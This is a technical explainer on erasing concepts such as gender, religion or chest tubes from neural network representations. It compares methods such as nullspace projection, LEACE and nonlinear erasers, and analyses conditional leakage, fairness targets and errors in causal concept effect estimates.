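Iterative nullspace projection leaves the trained model alone and edits H afterwards. Elazar and colleagues used it for amnesic probing. It repeats the single-direction edit described earlier, with a newly trained linear probe supplying each direction w:

H₁ = H − (w₁·H)w₁
H₂ = H₁ − (w₂·H₁)w₂

and so on. A probe's nullspace is the set of vectors along which its output doesn't change, so each step moves H into the nullspace of the latest probe. The procedure stops when a new linear probe does no better than a constant guess.

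Removing a concept from a model's representations can take many rounds. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) ran 20 rounds to remove part-of-speech information from BERT, which deleted 360 of its 768 dimensions. Afterward, a new probe could still predict part of speech better than always choosing the most common one.

### When the probe relies on the wrong features

Both methods depend on a classifier to identify the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that such a classifier will often rely on other features too. Their proof starts from conditions that ought to make the probe's job easy:

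1. H divides neatly into concept features and task features.
2. The concept features alone are enough for a linear probe to predict the concept without error.
3. Among the examples closest to that probe's boundary, the task features also predict the concept.
4. Training chooses the probe with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example.

It follows that the trained probe gives some weight to the task features, even though this doesn't make it any more accurate.

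Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem using a representation with one coordinate for profession and one for gender. In the invented numbers below, the first coordinate is positive for nurses and negative for surgeons, and the second is positive for women and negative for men.

| Person | Original H | H after one projection |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, nurse | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Man, surgeon | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
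| Woman, surgeon | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Man, nurse | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

A gender probe that uses only the second coordinate makes no errors and has a margin of 1. A probe that weights both coordinates equally also makes no errors, but everyone is 1.41 from its boundary, so max-margin training produces this probe instead.

Removing the tilted direction replaces the profession coordinate p with (p − g)/2, where g is the gender coordinate. A profession classifier that uses only the sign of the first coordinate therefore ignores gender before the projection but depends on it afterward. A new female nurse at (1, 2) moves to (−0.5, 0.5) and is now classified as a surgeon, while the male nurse at (1, −3) is still classified as a nurse. A second projection would move every point to (0, 0) and destroy what is left of both features. Kumar and colleagues prove that the first projection mixes or damages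 the task features in this way, and that enough further projections can reduce H to zero.

Their argument against adversarial training is similar. Suppose the encoder has to compress both coordinates into one number, and the woman surgeon and the male nurse are now at (−3, 1) and (3, −1). If the encoder uses profession alone, the task classifier has a margin of 1. If it gives gender equal weight, the margin is 1.41. Either way, an adversary that checks only whether the number is positive predicts gender correctly for two of the four people. Because the adversary's score is the same for both encoders, the larger margin favours the one that uses gender.

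Real representations are probably harder to probe than the proofs suggest, because the proofs assume that H divides neatly and that the concept features are error-free. The condition about the closest examples matters most. Balancing the whole dataset doesn't stop this condition from holding, because it concerns only a few examples, and with hundreds of dimensions some combination of task features can usually separate a few dozen points. The max-margin condition is an idealisation, since logistic regression approaches the max-margin solution only after very long training on perfectly separable data, and training of real probes usually stops earlier. The proofs also assume a fixed encoder with at most a linear layer on top, whereas adversarial training normally changes the whole encoder. The most important limitation is that the proof shows only that the weight on the task features isn't zero,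 and a tiny weight would do little harm.

Kumar and colleagues therefore ran experiments without these restrictions. They started with classifiers that didn't use the concept because it was held constant in the training data. A good removal method should not change such a classifier's decisions. One classifier detected contradictions between sentences, with negation words such as "never" as the concept. Two others performed the tweet tasks from Elazar and Goldberg's study, with race or gender as the concept. The last detected number words in artificial sentences, with sentence length as the concept.

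Repeated nullspace projection reduced the contradiction classifier to chance accuracy whenever the concept and the task label were associated in the probe's training data. It also reduced both tweet classifiers to below 60% accuracy. Stopping after fewer rounds was not safe either. In one version of the artificial task, accuracy began to fall after about seven rounds. By then, changing the sentence length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before the removal.

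To measure reliance on the concept in the real datasets, the researchers looked at examples that break the usual association, such as contradictions without negation words. Their spuriousness score is

|1 − (accuracy on these examples) / (a clean classifier's accuracy on them)|

so a classifier that gets 60% where a clean one gets 80% scores 0.25. Adversarial training lowered the score for the contradiction task but left it well above zero, and it made no significant difference for the tweet tasks. When the team applied it to a clean contradiction classifier, the score rose. General damage to a classifier could also raise this score. But on the artificial sentences, where the researchers could change the concept directly, the score closely tracked the effect of doing so, with a correlation of 0.83.

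Kumar and colleagues also point out that Elazar and Goldberg's attackers show only that race can be recovered from H, not that the sentiment classifier uses race.

### Equalising the averages

LEACE removes a concept without training a probe. Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear probe can predict the concept from H better than a constant guess exactly when every concept group has the same average H. In that case, H is linearly guarded. They score probes with a convex penalty, such as the one in logistic regression, so a linear probe's average penalty within a group is at least as large as its penalty at the group's average point. If all the groups share one average point, the probe can do no better than always guessing its output at that point. If the averages differ, a small weight along the difference between them improves the prediction.

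For a yes-or-no concept, let μ be the overall average of H and δ the difference between the two group averages. The covariance matrix Σ records how the coordinates vary together. Belrose and colleagues' formula then becomes

H′ = H − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(H − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The calculation rescales H so that it varies equally in every direction, removes the direction that separates the group averages, and then undoes the rescaling. Of all the linear edits that make the group averages equal, this one changes H the least in average squared distance.

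The four people in the table show LEACE's advantage over a tilted probe. The women's average is (0, 2) and the men's is (0, −2), so the groups differ only along the gender coordinate. LEACE replaces that coordinate with the value that profession predicts. Both nurses move to (1, −1) and both surgeons to (−1, 1), which removes gender completely and leaves profession intact. Profession stays intact because half of each gender are nurses. If most of the women were nurses, the averages would differ in profession too, and LEACE would have to remove some information about profession.

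On real data, LEACE changes representations much less than nullspace projection does. It removed part-of-speech information from BERT by deleting 17 dimensions instead of 360. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of online biographies, accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between how often the classifier correctly identified men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the classifier on the erased representations, the gap rose to 0.158, probably because the new classifier used gender information that remained among people with the same profession.

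Elazar and colleagues found that later layers can make a concept readable again after it is erased at an earlier one. Belrose and colleagues therefore developed concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer in turn, fitting it each time to the vectors produced by the layers already edited. Scrubbing part-of-speech information from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, a 2023 language model, raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions had no effect. An older method, which also equalises the class averages but ignores correlations between coordinates, raised the loss to 3.24 and so would have made parts of speech look more than twice as important to the model.

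A nonlinear probe may still be able to recover the concept after LEACE. In the earlier example where H contains Y and C XOR Y, the group averages are already equal, so LEACE would leave H unchanged, and a nonlinear probe could still compute C by combining the two components.

*MANCE* measures how much this matters in practice across 39 combinations of a language model and a concept (gender, sycophancy or the safety of an answer). New nonlinear attackers were more accurate than always guessing the most common answer, by an average of about 18 percentage points after LEACE and about 14 after nullspace projection. On CLIP's image vectors, with facial attributes such as "wearing lipstick" as the concepts, this advantage was only 4 to 7 points after linear methods. Concepts may be easier to remove from image vectors, but the attackers may also have been weaker because they had only 1,200 training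 images, compared with 7,200 texts.

### Erasing nonlinear traces

To defeat every possible probe, an eraser has to give all concept groups the same distribution of H′, and not just the same average. LEOPARD, the method that Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, propose, still uses a projection, H′ = UUᵀH. The matrix U has r perpendicular columns of length one, so the projection keeps r dimensions. To compare two representations, the method uses a similarity

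k(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖² / 2σ²)

which is close to 1 for near neighbours and close to 0 for distant points, with σ setting what counts as near. Training then looks for the U that minimises

(average k within group 0) + (average k within group 1) − 2 × (average k between the groups)

With unlimited data, this equals zero only when the two groups have identical distributions. A smaller r makes the concept harder to recover but also removes more of the other information. LEOPARD usually worked better when the researchers applied LEACE first.

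Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, uses a related measure called HSIC. Roughly, HSIC tests whether any smooth function of H′ is correlated with the concept, and with suitable settings it is zero only if H′ and the concept are independent. Obliviator trains an encoder to reduce this dependence while keeping H′ dependent on the original H and, if available, on the task labels. It then gives more weight to the informative directions that are uncorrelated with the concept, and repeats the process.

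Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, preserve information more directly. One network computes H′ from H, and a second network d tries to reconstruct H from H′ and the concept. Training minimises

average ‖H − d(H′, C)‖² + λ HSIC(H′, C)

The second network receives the concept separately, so H′ can omit it, but the reconstruction fails if H′ omits anything else.

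Several papers have tested these methods on gender in BERT's representations of biographies. In the table below, FaRM and KRaM are slightly older neural erasers. The first five rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger, and the last two from Simai and colleagues.

| Method | Gender recovered | Profession predicted |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
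| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Obliviator with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 74% |

Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time, so most of these methods come close to complete erasure by this test. They differ much more in what other information they destroy. The two papers used different attackers, so differences of one or two points are meaningless, but the improvement in profession accuracy is too large to dismiss. Race in tweets was harder for LEOPARD to remove. Attackers still reached about 57% accuracy when it kept only 15 dimensions, compared with 53.7% for FaRM and KRaM.

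The damage also depends on which model produced the representations. Obliviator erased gender with only a mild loss of accuracy in predicting profession when it used representations from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter language model and had access to the profession labels. Akbari and colleagues suggest that more capable models keep the two kinds of information more separate.

*MANCE* restricts how erasure can change H. Its strongest version starts with LEACE and then removes the main differences in how the two groups vary around their average. Next, it repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and moves each representation to make the concept harder for the probe to identify, but only along directions in which similar, unedited representations naturally differ. When a control probe's accuracy could fall by at most one point, attackers averaged 1.6 points above the accuracy of always guessing the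 most common answer, compared with 4.3 for Obliviator. With a three-point limit, MANCE reduced this average to 0.0. It stayed within the one-point limit in 33 of the 39 text settings and within the three-point limit in 37.

These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose when to stop each method using the attacker's score on the same test data that they report, and their attacker was a small network. *MANCE* presents the results as measurements, not guarantees. The figures don't contradict Akbari and colleagues' finding that Obliviator can reduce attackers to chance performance, because Obliviator often does so by damaging other information more than these limits allow.

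### When perfect erasure is possible, and what it costs

An eraser that outputs the same vector for every meme removes religion perfectly and is useless. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much information an eraser can keep while making I(H′;C) exactly zero. It assumes that H has a finite number of possible values and that each value occurs in only one concept group. If there are more possible values of H than of C, some eraser can remove the concept perfectly without reducing everything to a constant. The information it keeps has a ceiling:

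I(H′;H) ≤ Ent(H | C)

Ent(H | C) is the entropy of H within the concept groups, which is the average number of bits that someone who already knows C needs to identify H.

An eraser can keep as many bits as the ceiling allows and still lose the information the task needs. Suppose memes are either religious or non-religious and either hateful or harmless, all four combinations are equally common, and H identifies the combination, so it contains 2 bits. If the eraser gives all hateful memes one output and all harmless memes another, H′ contains no information about religion and keeps 1 bit, which is the ceiling. But the eraser could instead give one output to hateful religious memes and harmless non-religious memes, and another to the rest. This also removes religion and keeps 1 bit, but half the memes behind each output are hateful, so H′ is useless for detecting hate.

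The paper hypothesises that an eraser can reach the ceiling only if the groups have the same distribution apart from the names of the values. For example, if one group has two kinds of meme in proportions of 70% and 30%, the other group must also have two kinds in those proportions. This is correct for an eraser that always gives the same output for the same H, but an eraser that can choose its outputs at random can reach the ceiling even when the groups don't meet this condition.

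Suppose half of the memes are religious, and that 50% of the religious memes and 20% of the others are hateful. The eraser can divide them among three outputs:

| Kind of meme | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious, harmless | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Religious, hateful | 0% | 30% | 20% |
| Other, harmless | 50% | 30% | 0% |
| Other, hateful | 0% | 0% | 20% |

The percentages are shares of all religious memes or of all other memes. Both groups produce the three outputs in the same proportions, so H′ contains no information about religion. Someone who knows whether a meme is religious can still work out from H′ whether it is hateful, so the eraser keeps the 0.86 bits that the ceiling allows.

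A classifier that receives only H′ can't do this. Output 2 is equally likely to come from a hateful religious meme or a harmless non-religious one, so the classifier can be right at most 85% of the time. No perfect eraser can do better in this example, because if H′ is independent of religion, the classifier must label the same share of both groups hateful, although the true shares differ by 30 percentage points.

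Simai and colleagues' guarantee has a similar limit. It holds only if reconstruction is perfect, H′ is completely independent of C, and the concept is independent of everything else in H. In a simulation, they gradually made one other feature more dependent on the concept. Attackers recovered the concept no better than chance throughout, but the dependent feature became steadily harder to recover from H′, while unrelated features remained almost fully recoverable.

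*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* also tests its method on real data, including by erasing religion from OpenAI embeddings of online comments. The method left less information about religion than earlier erasers did, and predictions of the comments' toxicity became only slightly worse. But the method had to estimate the distribution of 3,072-dimensional vectors from a limited sample, so the mathematical guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

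Even when a perfect eraser exists, it may be impossible to find in practice. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that preventing every nonlinear attacker from recovering a concept, without destroying other information, is computationally infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, H could contain the concept in encrypted form. Every practical attacker would then predict the concept no better than chance, even though I(H;C) was as high as before.

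## Why removal tests mislead when the concept predicts the task label

In the collection described earlier, half of the memes are religious, and 50% of the religious memes and 20% of the others are hateful. This means 71% of the hateful memes are religious, so someone who learns only that a meme is hateful can guess that it is probably religious. Erasing religion from the representation H can't prevent this guess, because the guess doesn't use H.

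An attacker can predict religion from an erased representation in two ways. It can infer whether the meme is hateful and guess the religion from that, which He and colleagues call imputation. It can also use conditional leakage, the traces of religion that remain among memes with the same label. Common erasure tests don't distinguish between the two. When the concept and the task label are strongly associated, a representation can pass these tests and still reveal the concept.

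### How much the label alone reveals

Let β be the difference in the rate of Y = 1 between the two concept groups:

β = P(Y=1 | C=1) − P(Y=1 | C=0)

In the example, β is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Suppose an attacker knows only the label and ranks hateful memes above harmless ones. Its AUROC is the probability that it ranks a random religious meme above a random non-religious one, with ties counting half. It ranks the pair correctly when the religious meme is hateful and the other is harmless, which happens 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the time. It ranks them incorrectly in the reverse case, which happens 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of the time. The labels match in the remaining 50%, so the AUROC is 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65.

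For any other rates, the chance of a right order minus the chance of a wrong one still equals β. The general formula is therefore

AUROC from the label alone = ½ + |β|/2

The absolute value covers concepts that make the label less likely, because the attacker can then reverse its ranking. He and colleagues call this number the imputation ceiling. No attacker can exceed it if the erased representation contains no information about the concept beyond what the label provides, so a score above the ceiling proves conditional leakage. A lower score doesn't rule leakage out, because erasure may have made the label harder to recover while leaving other information about the concept.

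He and colleagues' main example is the hospital that shares chest X-ray vectors. The task is to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the concept is a chest tube, which doctors often insert to treat it. Their data contain 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. Of the 1,423 that show a tube, 88% also show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the rest. This makes β about 0.77. The ceiling, 0.5 + β/2, is 0.886 when calculated from the unrounded β.

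The diagnoses alone predict which patients have a tube with an AUROC of 0.886. To measure what the vectors add, He and colleagues compute a conditional AUROC, which compares patients only with others who have the same diagnosis. An ordinary AUROC gives these comparisons little weight in the Dunedin data, because about 80% of the pairs that contain one patient with a tube and one without also differ in diagnosis.

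### Why an eraser can't protect the concept both overall and within each label

Linear guardedness means that every linear score has the same average in both concept groups. Suppose a linear score of the erased vectors still detects pneumothorax, averaging 1 for patients who have it and 0 for those who don't, whether or not they have a tube. Its average in each group is then the group's pneumothorax rate, which is 0.88 among patients with a tube and 0.11 among the others, so the representation isn't linearly guarded.

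The same argument works with any numbers. If the score averages b for patients with a pneumothorax and a for those without, the two tube groups differ by

β(b − a)

This is zero only if β = 0 or b = a. When β isn't zero, linear guardedness therefore requires either that b = a, so the score no longer carries a linear signal about the task, or that patients with the same diagnosis have different average scores depending on whether they have a tube.

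One way to make the two tube groups equal is to lower the score of every patient with a tube by 0.77:

| Patient | Average score with no leakage within diagnoses | Average score after equalising the tube groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, tube | 1 | 0.23 |
| Pneumothorax, no tube | 1 | 1 |
| No pneumothorax, tube | 0 | −0.77 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Patients with and without a tube now both have an average score of 0.11. But among patients with a pneumothorax, a low score now indicates a tube. The score is also worse at its original task, because treated patients look much more like patients with neither condition.

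A more powerful eraser doesn't avoid the conflict. He et al. prove that if H′ is completely independent of the concept but still informative about the label, and β isn't zero, H′ must depend on the concept among inputs with the same label. β = 0 doesn't guarantee safety either, as the XOR example showed. LEACE removes only one direction for a yes-or-no concept, and the concept may lie along a different direction in hateful memes than in harmless ones.

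### X-rays that pass both audits

He and colleagues tested LEACE on vectors from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. They used different patients to fit the eraser, train the attackers and run the final tests. They tried a logistic regression and a small neural network as attackers and used whichever did better on validation data. For the conditional test, the attacker also received the diagnosis.

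The erased vectors passed two common audits. The first trains a linear probe for the concept on the data used to fit the eraser and tests it on the same data. The probe's AUROC was exactly 0.5, but LEACE guarantees this by construction, so it is not evidence about new patients or nonlinear attackers. The second compares an ordinary attack with the imputation ceiling. The attack reached 0.804, well below the ceiling of 0.886, so the vectors seemed to reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis.

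Within diagnosis groups, however, the attacker's AUROC was 0.771 after LEACE erasure, compared with 0.870 before, so the attacker kept almost three quarters of its original advantage over guessing. This result is unlikely to be due to chance, because the AUROC rarely exceeded 0.58 when the researchers shuffled the tube labels within each diagnosis before training the attacker.

Most of this leakage was nonlinear. The logistic regression reached only 0.606 within diagnosis groups, and part of that came from fitting the eraser on a limited sample. To remove this error, He and colleagues fitted LEACE on the same vectors that they released. The logistic regression then reached 0.564 among patients without a pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with one. The linear conflict therefore made some leakage unavoidable, but the amount was small in this case.

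LEACE had a much larger effect on the diagnosis. The AUROC of a linear pneumothorax detector fell from 0.907 to 0.731. The detector ranked a treated pneumothorax above an X-ray with neither condition 95% of the time before erasure and 61% afterwards. The drop was smaller for untreated cases, from 89% to 81%, as in the invented scores above.

A neural network detector lost only 0.021, so most of the information about the diagnosis remained in a form that a linear detector couldn't use. Its pneumothorax scores also ranked patients by tube status with an AUROC of 0.880, almost at the ceiling. LEACE had therefore mainly made the link between diagnosis and tube unusable by linear models.

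A hospital can estimate in advance how much removal will lower a linear detector's AUROC. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, and the detector works equally well for patients with and without a tube, the separation between treated cases and X-rays with neither condition shrinks to 1 − β of its original size. With β = 0.77, an AUROC of 0.89 for this comparison would fall to 0.61. He and colleagues used a more general version to predict how much of the overall loss would come from comparing patients who differ in tube status. They predicted 0.146 and measured 0.128.

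### Faces with weaker associations

The chest-tube result comes from one pair of labels with an unusually strong association. To test other cases, He and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes, such as "smiling" and "wearing lipstick". They studied 85 pairs of attributes, treating one as the task and the other as the concept, with vectors from four image models, including CLIP. The size of β ranged from about 0 to 0.68, with the strongest association between smiling and high cheekbones.

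The table gives the range of average AUROCs across the four models after LEACE.

| Attacker | AUROC for the concept |
|---|---|
| Linear, tested on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.500 |
| Linear, tested on new photographs | 0.538–0.554 |
| Neural network, tested on new photographs | 0.863–0.903 |
| Better of the two, within each task label | 0.860–0.900 |

Depending on the model, LEACE left between 91.5% and 97.3% of the conditional leakage. But an ordinary neural network attack that didn't use the task label was almost as successful, and the two measures differed by about 0.003 on average. For these pairs, anyone who tried a nonlinear attacker would have noticed the problem without measuring leakage within each label. The results mainly confirm that LEACE offers little protection against nonlinear attackers.

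The effect of the association is clearer with linear attackers. For CLIP, a logistic regression given the task label reached 0.579 on average, and 0.619 in the third of pairs with the strongest associations. This matches the derivation, in which more of the concept must remain within labels when β is larger, if the task signal survives.

### Erasing within each label

He and colleagues propose a variant called task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE). It compares the average vectors of patients with and without a tube, first among patients with a pneumothorax and then among patients without one. This gives at most two directions, which the method removes from every vector. The hospital needs the diagnosis and the tube status to fit the eraser, but it can then apply the same formula to new X-rays without needing either label.

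TC-LEACE is designed to keep the difference between the diagnoses, including any information the diagnosis gives about whether a patient has a tube. Among patients in the fitting data who share a diagnosis, those with and without a tube have the same average on any linear score. This guarantee does not extend to nonlinear attackers.

| Prediction from the X-ray vectors | Before erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
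|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, ordinary attack | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within diagnosis groups | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Pneumothorax, linear detector | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network detector | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the linear detector's loss, and its conditional leakage was practically the same as LEACE's. Someone who ran only the ordinary attack would wrongly conclude that TC-LEACE leaked more.

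TC-LEACE improves accuracy more than privacy, because an attacker could still identify tubes within diagnosis groups. On new patients, the logistic regression did slightly better after TC-LEACE (0.624) than after LEACE (0.606). Tubes are rare among patients without a pneumothorax, so the researchers had only about 100 examples to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. When they instead fitted both erasers on the released vectors, a neural network attacker reached 0.655 within diagnosis groups after TC-LEACE and 0.740 after LEACE. With enough data, erasing within each label may therefore also protect the concept better.

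On the faces, one hypothesis that He and colleagues had fixed in advance failed: that TC-LEACE would reduce the linear detector's loss on pairs of photographs that differ in the concept. The average reduction was about 0.007, which wasn't statistically significant after correction for twelve tests (adjusted p-values between 0.056 and 0.109). TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of this loss in the third of pairs with the strongest associations, but made it slightly larger in the weakest third. This fits the theory, because there is little loss to avoid when β is near zero, but the researchers treated the comparison as descriptive. TC-LEACE is probably worth using only when the association is strong.

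Another defence made conditional leakage worse. Post-hoc orthogonalisation, which other researchers proposed for chest X-ray vectors, estimates the average difference between the concept groups and subtracts it from the vectors. This raised a neural network attacker's AUROC within diagnosis groups from 0.877 to 0.944 with RAD-DINO, and from 0.803 to 0.946 with BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and text.

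In the invented scores, most of the difference between patients with and without a tube comes from their diagnoses. Subtracting that difference from the scores of patients with a tube moves them away from the scores of other patients with the same diagnosis, so the correction itself makes patients with a tube identifiable.

### The same problem in text

He and colleagues studied only vectors from images, with yes-or-no tasks and concepts. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) tested seven existing erasers and a new method on one image dataset and three text datasets. In all four datasets, the concept agreed with the task label in 88% to 95% of the training examples.

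An eraser's result counted only if an ordinary linear probe scored below 10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Further tests then used a separate linear probe for each task label, trained only on examples with that label, and a nonlinear probe trained on all the data. The table shows how well these probes recovered the concept after LEACE.

| Task | Concept | Linear, within labels | Nonlinear, all data |
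|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird or water bird? | Land or water background | 72 | 75 |
| Surgeon or nurse? | Gender | 95 | 98 |
| Did the tweet mention another user? | Dialect | 38 | 55 |
| Is the comment toxic? | Mention of gender or sexual orientation | 33 | 36 |

A score of 95 means the probe was right about 97.5% of the time, averaged over the two concept groups. Linear leakage within labels is much larger here than in the X-rays. One reason may be that Pont and Garth trained a separate probe for each label, while He and colleagues' logistic regression had to use the same direction for both diagnoses.

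Pont and Garth's method changes the representation to separate the task from the concept before another eraser runs. In the bird photographs, accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background rose from 14% with LEACE alone to 74%. Linear leakage within labels fell from 72 to 61, but nonlinear leakage rose slightly, from 75 to 79. In the comments, linear leakage within labels fell from 33 to 10, but nonlinear leakage again barely changed. Better task accuracy and a low score on the ordinary linear test were therefore poor indicators of how much of the concept remained.

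### Full independence or independence given the label

An eraser can aim to make H′ independent of the concept altogether, or only among inputs with the same task label:

Full independence: H′ ⊥ C

Independence given the task label: H′ ⊥ C | Y

Researchers disagree about which target is right. Akbari and colleagues describe the goal of erasure as protection against all adversaries, and they aim for full independence. Simai and colleagues also aim for full independence. If the hospital achieved this, a stranger who received only the vectors could learn nothing from them about whether a patient had tubes, even through the diagnosis.

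Full independence also limits the harm from biased labels. If annotators flag harmless religious memes as hateful, independence given the label allows a classifier to reproduce their bias. Full independence forces the classifier to flag equal shares of religious and non-religious memes.

This protection forces the classifier to make errors when the true rates differ between the two groups. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that the groups' error rates must then add up to at least |β|, the difference between the true rates. For pneumothorax and chest tubes, that sum is at least 77 percentage points.

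Parikh and colleagues compared the two targets on five datasets of personal or community records, after removing half of the positive examples from the group that had fewer. The table gives AUROCs for a Dutch dataset:

| Target | Task | Group membership, overall | Group membership, within labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Full independence | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Independence given the label | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

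Aiming for full independence made group membership easier to recover within labels in three of the five datasets. For two chest X-ray tasks, the choice of target made almost no difference. Both targets reduced recovery of group membership from 0.98 to about 0.6 and lowered task AUROC by only about 0.01, probably because disease rates differed less between the groups.

Independence given the label is also more stable than full independence. It still holds if the label becomes more common in one group, as long as the inputs with each label stay the same. Full independence can fail then because it depends on a particular mix of labels in each group. Parikh and colleagues conclude that full independence is neither desirable nor sufficient for fairness.

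*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) proves more generally that if the training and test data come from the same distribution, erasing sensitive information that an ordinary model would have used must harm performance. Erasure might still help when the training data are biased in a way that the test data are not.

Requiring independence given the label creates its own problems. If patients in one group tend to have more severe disease, erasure has to remove that difference, so the same vector may represent a mild case in one group and a severe case in the other. Parikh and colleagues also note that this requirement generally prevents a risk score from being equally well calibrated in both groups, so a score of 30% could correspond to a different actual risk in each.

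It also permits every inference that the label permits. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) calls this fundamental leakage and shows that it can include information people wouldn't expect to reveal. A patient who agrees to share a diagnosis may not realise that others can infer from it that the patient is much more likely to have a chest tube.

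Stadler et al. also prove that when the true label is uncertain, a useful representation must exceed the fundamental leakage for at least one attribute. For example, a representation might contain only the estimated probability that a meme is hateful. Among memes that annotators labelled hateful, that probability would still distinguish borderline cases, such as those at 55%, from obvious ones. He et al. avoid this impossibility result by protecting only one chosen concept.

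The right target also depends on the causal direction between label and input. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) studies predictors whose output would stay the same if only the concept changed. When the label causes the input, as when a collapsed lung changes an X-ray, the output of such a predictor must be independent of the concept given the label.

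In meme classification, the label depends on the meme, because annotators choose the label after seeing it. If the concept and the label are associated through a common cause, and not through the way researchers selected the memes, the predictions of a classifier that ignores the concept must be independent of the concept. If the association comes only from that selection, and the parts of the meme unaffected by the concept would be enough to predict the label without it, the predictions must be independent of the concept among memes with the same label. Enforcing the wrong condition may leave the classifier using the concept, or may remove more information than necessary.

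When a hospital shares the vectors, the choice depends mostly on what the recipient is allowed to know. If the hospital has agreed to reveal the diagnosis, hiding what the diagnosis implies about tubes lowers accuracy and adds little privacy. If recipients shouldn't be able to infer the tube in any way, the hospital must either make the vectors fully independent of the tube and accept a worse detector, or not share them.

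Neither target is enough to show how strongly a classifier responds to a concept. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that no set of independence conditions limits how often a yes-or-no prediction would change if the concept changed. The earlier XOR classifier met the condition for full independence, yet its output flipped for every meme when the concept changed.

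## How residual information distorts estimates of a concept's causal effect

To measure how strongly a classifier responds to religion in the Ramadan meme, a researcher would have to compare the classifier's score for the meme with its score for the same meme without the religious content. That version doesn't exist, so researchers mask the concept and use the masked meme instead. If concept information remains after masking, the comparison usually underestimates the effect. If the mask also removes other information, the estimate can be too high or too low.

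### The effect and its substitute

Goyal and colleagues define the average causal concept effect as

E[f(X) | do(C=1)] − E[f(X) | do(C=0)]

where E is an average over inputs. The individual effect makes the same comparison for one input. If X is a meme that contains the concept and X0 is the counterfactual input without it, the individual effect is f(X) − f(X0).

An average of zero can hide large individual effects, as in the earlier XOR example, where changes of +1 and −1 cancelled.

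The effect also depends on the process that produces the inputs, which Goyal and colleagues include in their definition. A classifier may respond differently to street photographs with one stock picture of a mosque pasted into them than to photographs of real mosques.

In an experiment simple enough to control completely, researchers trained a classifier to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using data in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Changing a bar's colour didn't change the prediction, so the effect of colour was zero. But TCAV, an explanation method that measures how the output changes along a concept's direction in the representation, gave colour a score of 1.0. The score was zero when the colours were balanced, so the correlation in the data probably caused the error.

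For most concepts, nobody can produce X0 as easily as a recoloured bar. The usual substitute is

f(X) − f(m(X))

where m(X) is the masked input. The mask can also act on the representation, in which case f(m(X)) is the score that the classifier computes from the edited representation. The meme classifier with removable concepts bases its effect score on this kind of comparison too. A mask can only take a concept away, so the averages below cover only inputs that contain the concept.

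### Two errors that can cancel

The error in this substitute has two parts. To separate them, imagine applying the same mask to X0, which has no concept to remove. Adding and subtracting f(m(X0)) gives

estimate − true effect
= E[f(X) − f(m(X))] − E[f(X) − f(X0)]
= E[f(X0) − f(m(X))]
= E[f(X0) − f(m(X0))] − E[f(m(X)) − f(m(X0))]
= D − R

D, the collateral damage, is how much the mask lowers the score of a meme that never had the concept. R, the residual response, is how much the score of a masked meme still depends on whether the original had the concept. The identity is exact for any classifier and any mask.

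Suppose a classifier computes

f = 0.1 + 0.25t + 0.25v + 0.2w

where t is 1 if the caption expresses religion, v is 1 if the picture does, and w is 1 if the meme has some innocent feature that often accompanies religion. For a meme with all three, f(X) = 0.8. Without the religious content, t and v are 0 but w is still 1, so f(X0) = 0.3 and the true effect is 0.5.

A mask that deletes t and w but leaves v gives a score of 0.35, and so an estimate of 0.45. This looks like a small error, but the residual response is 0.25 and the collateral damage is 0.2. The two happen to cancel almost completely. Other masks give very different estimates for the same meme:

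| What the mask deletes | Estimate | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| t and w | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| t only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| t, v and w | 0.70 | 0 | 0.20 |
| t and v | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

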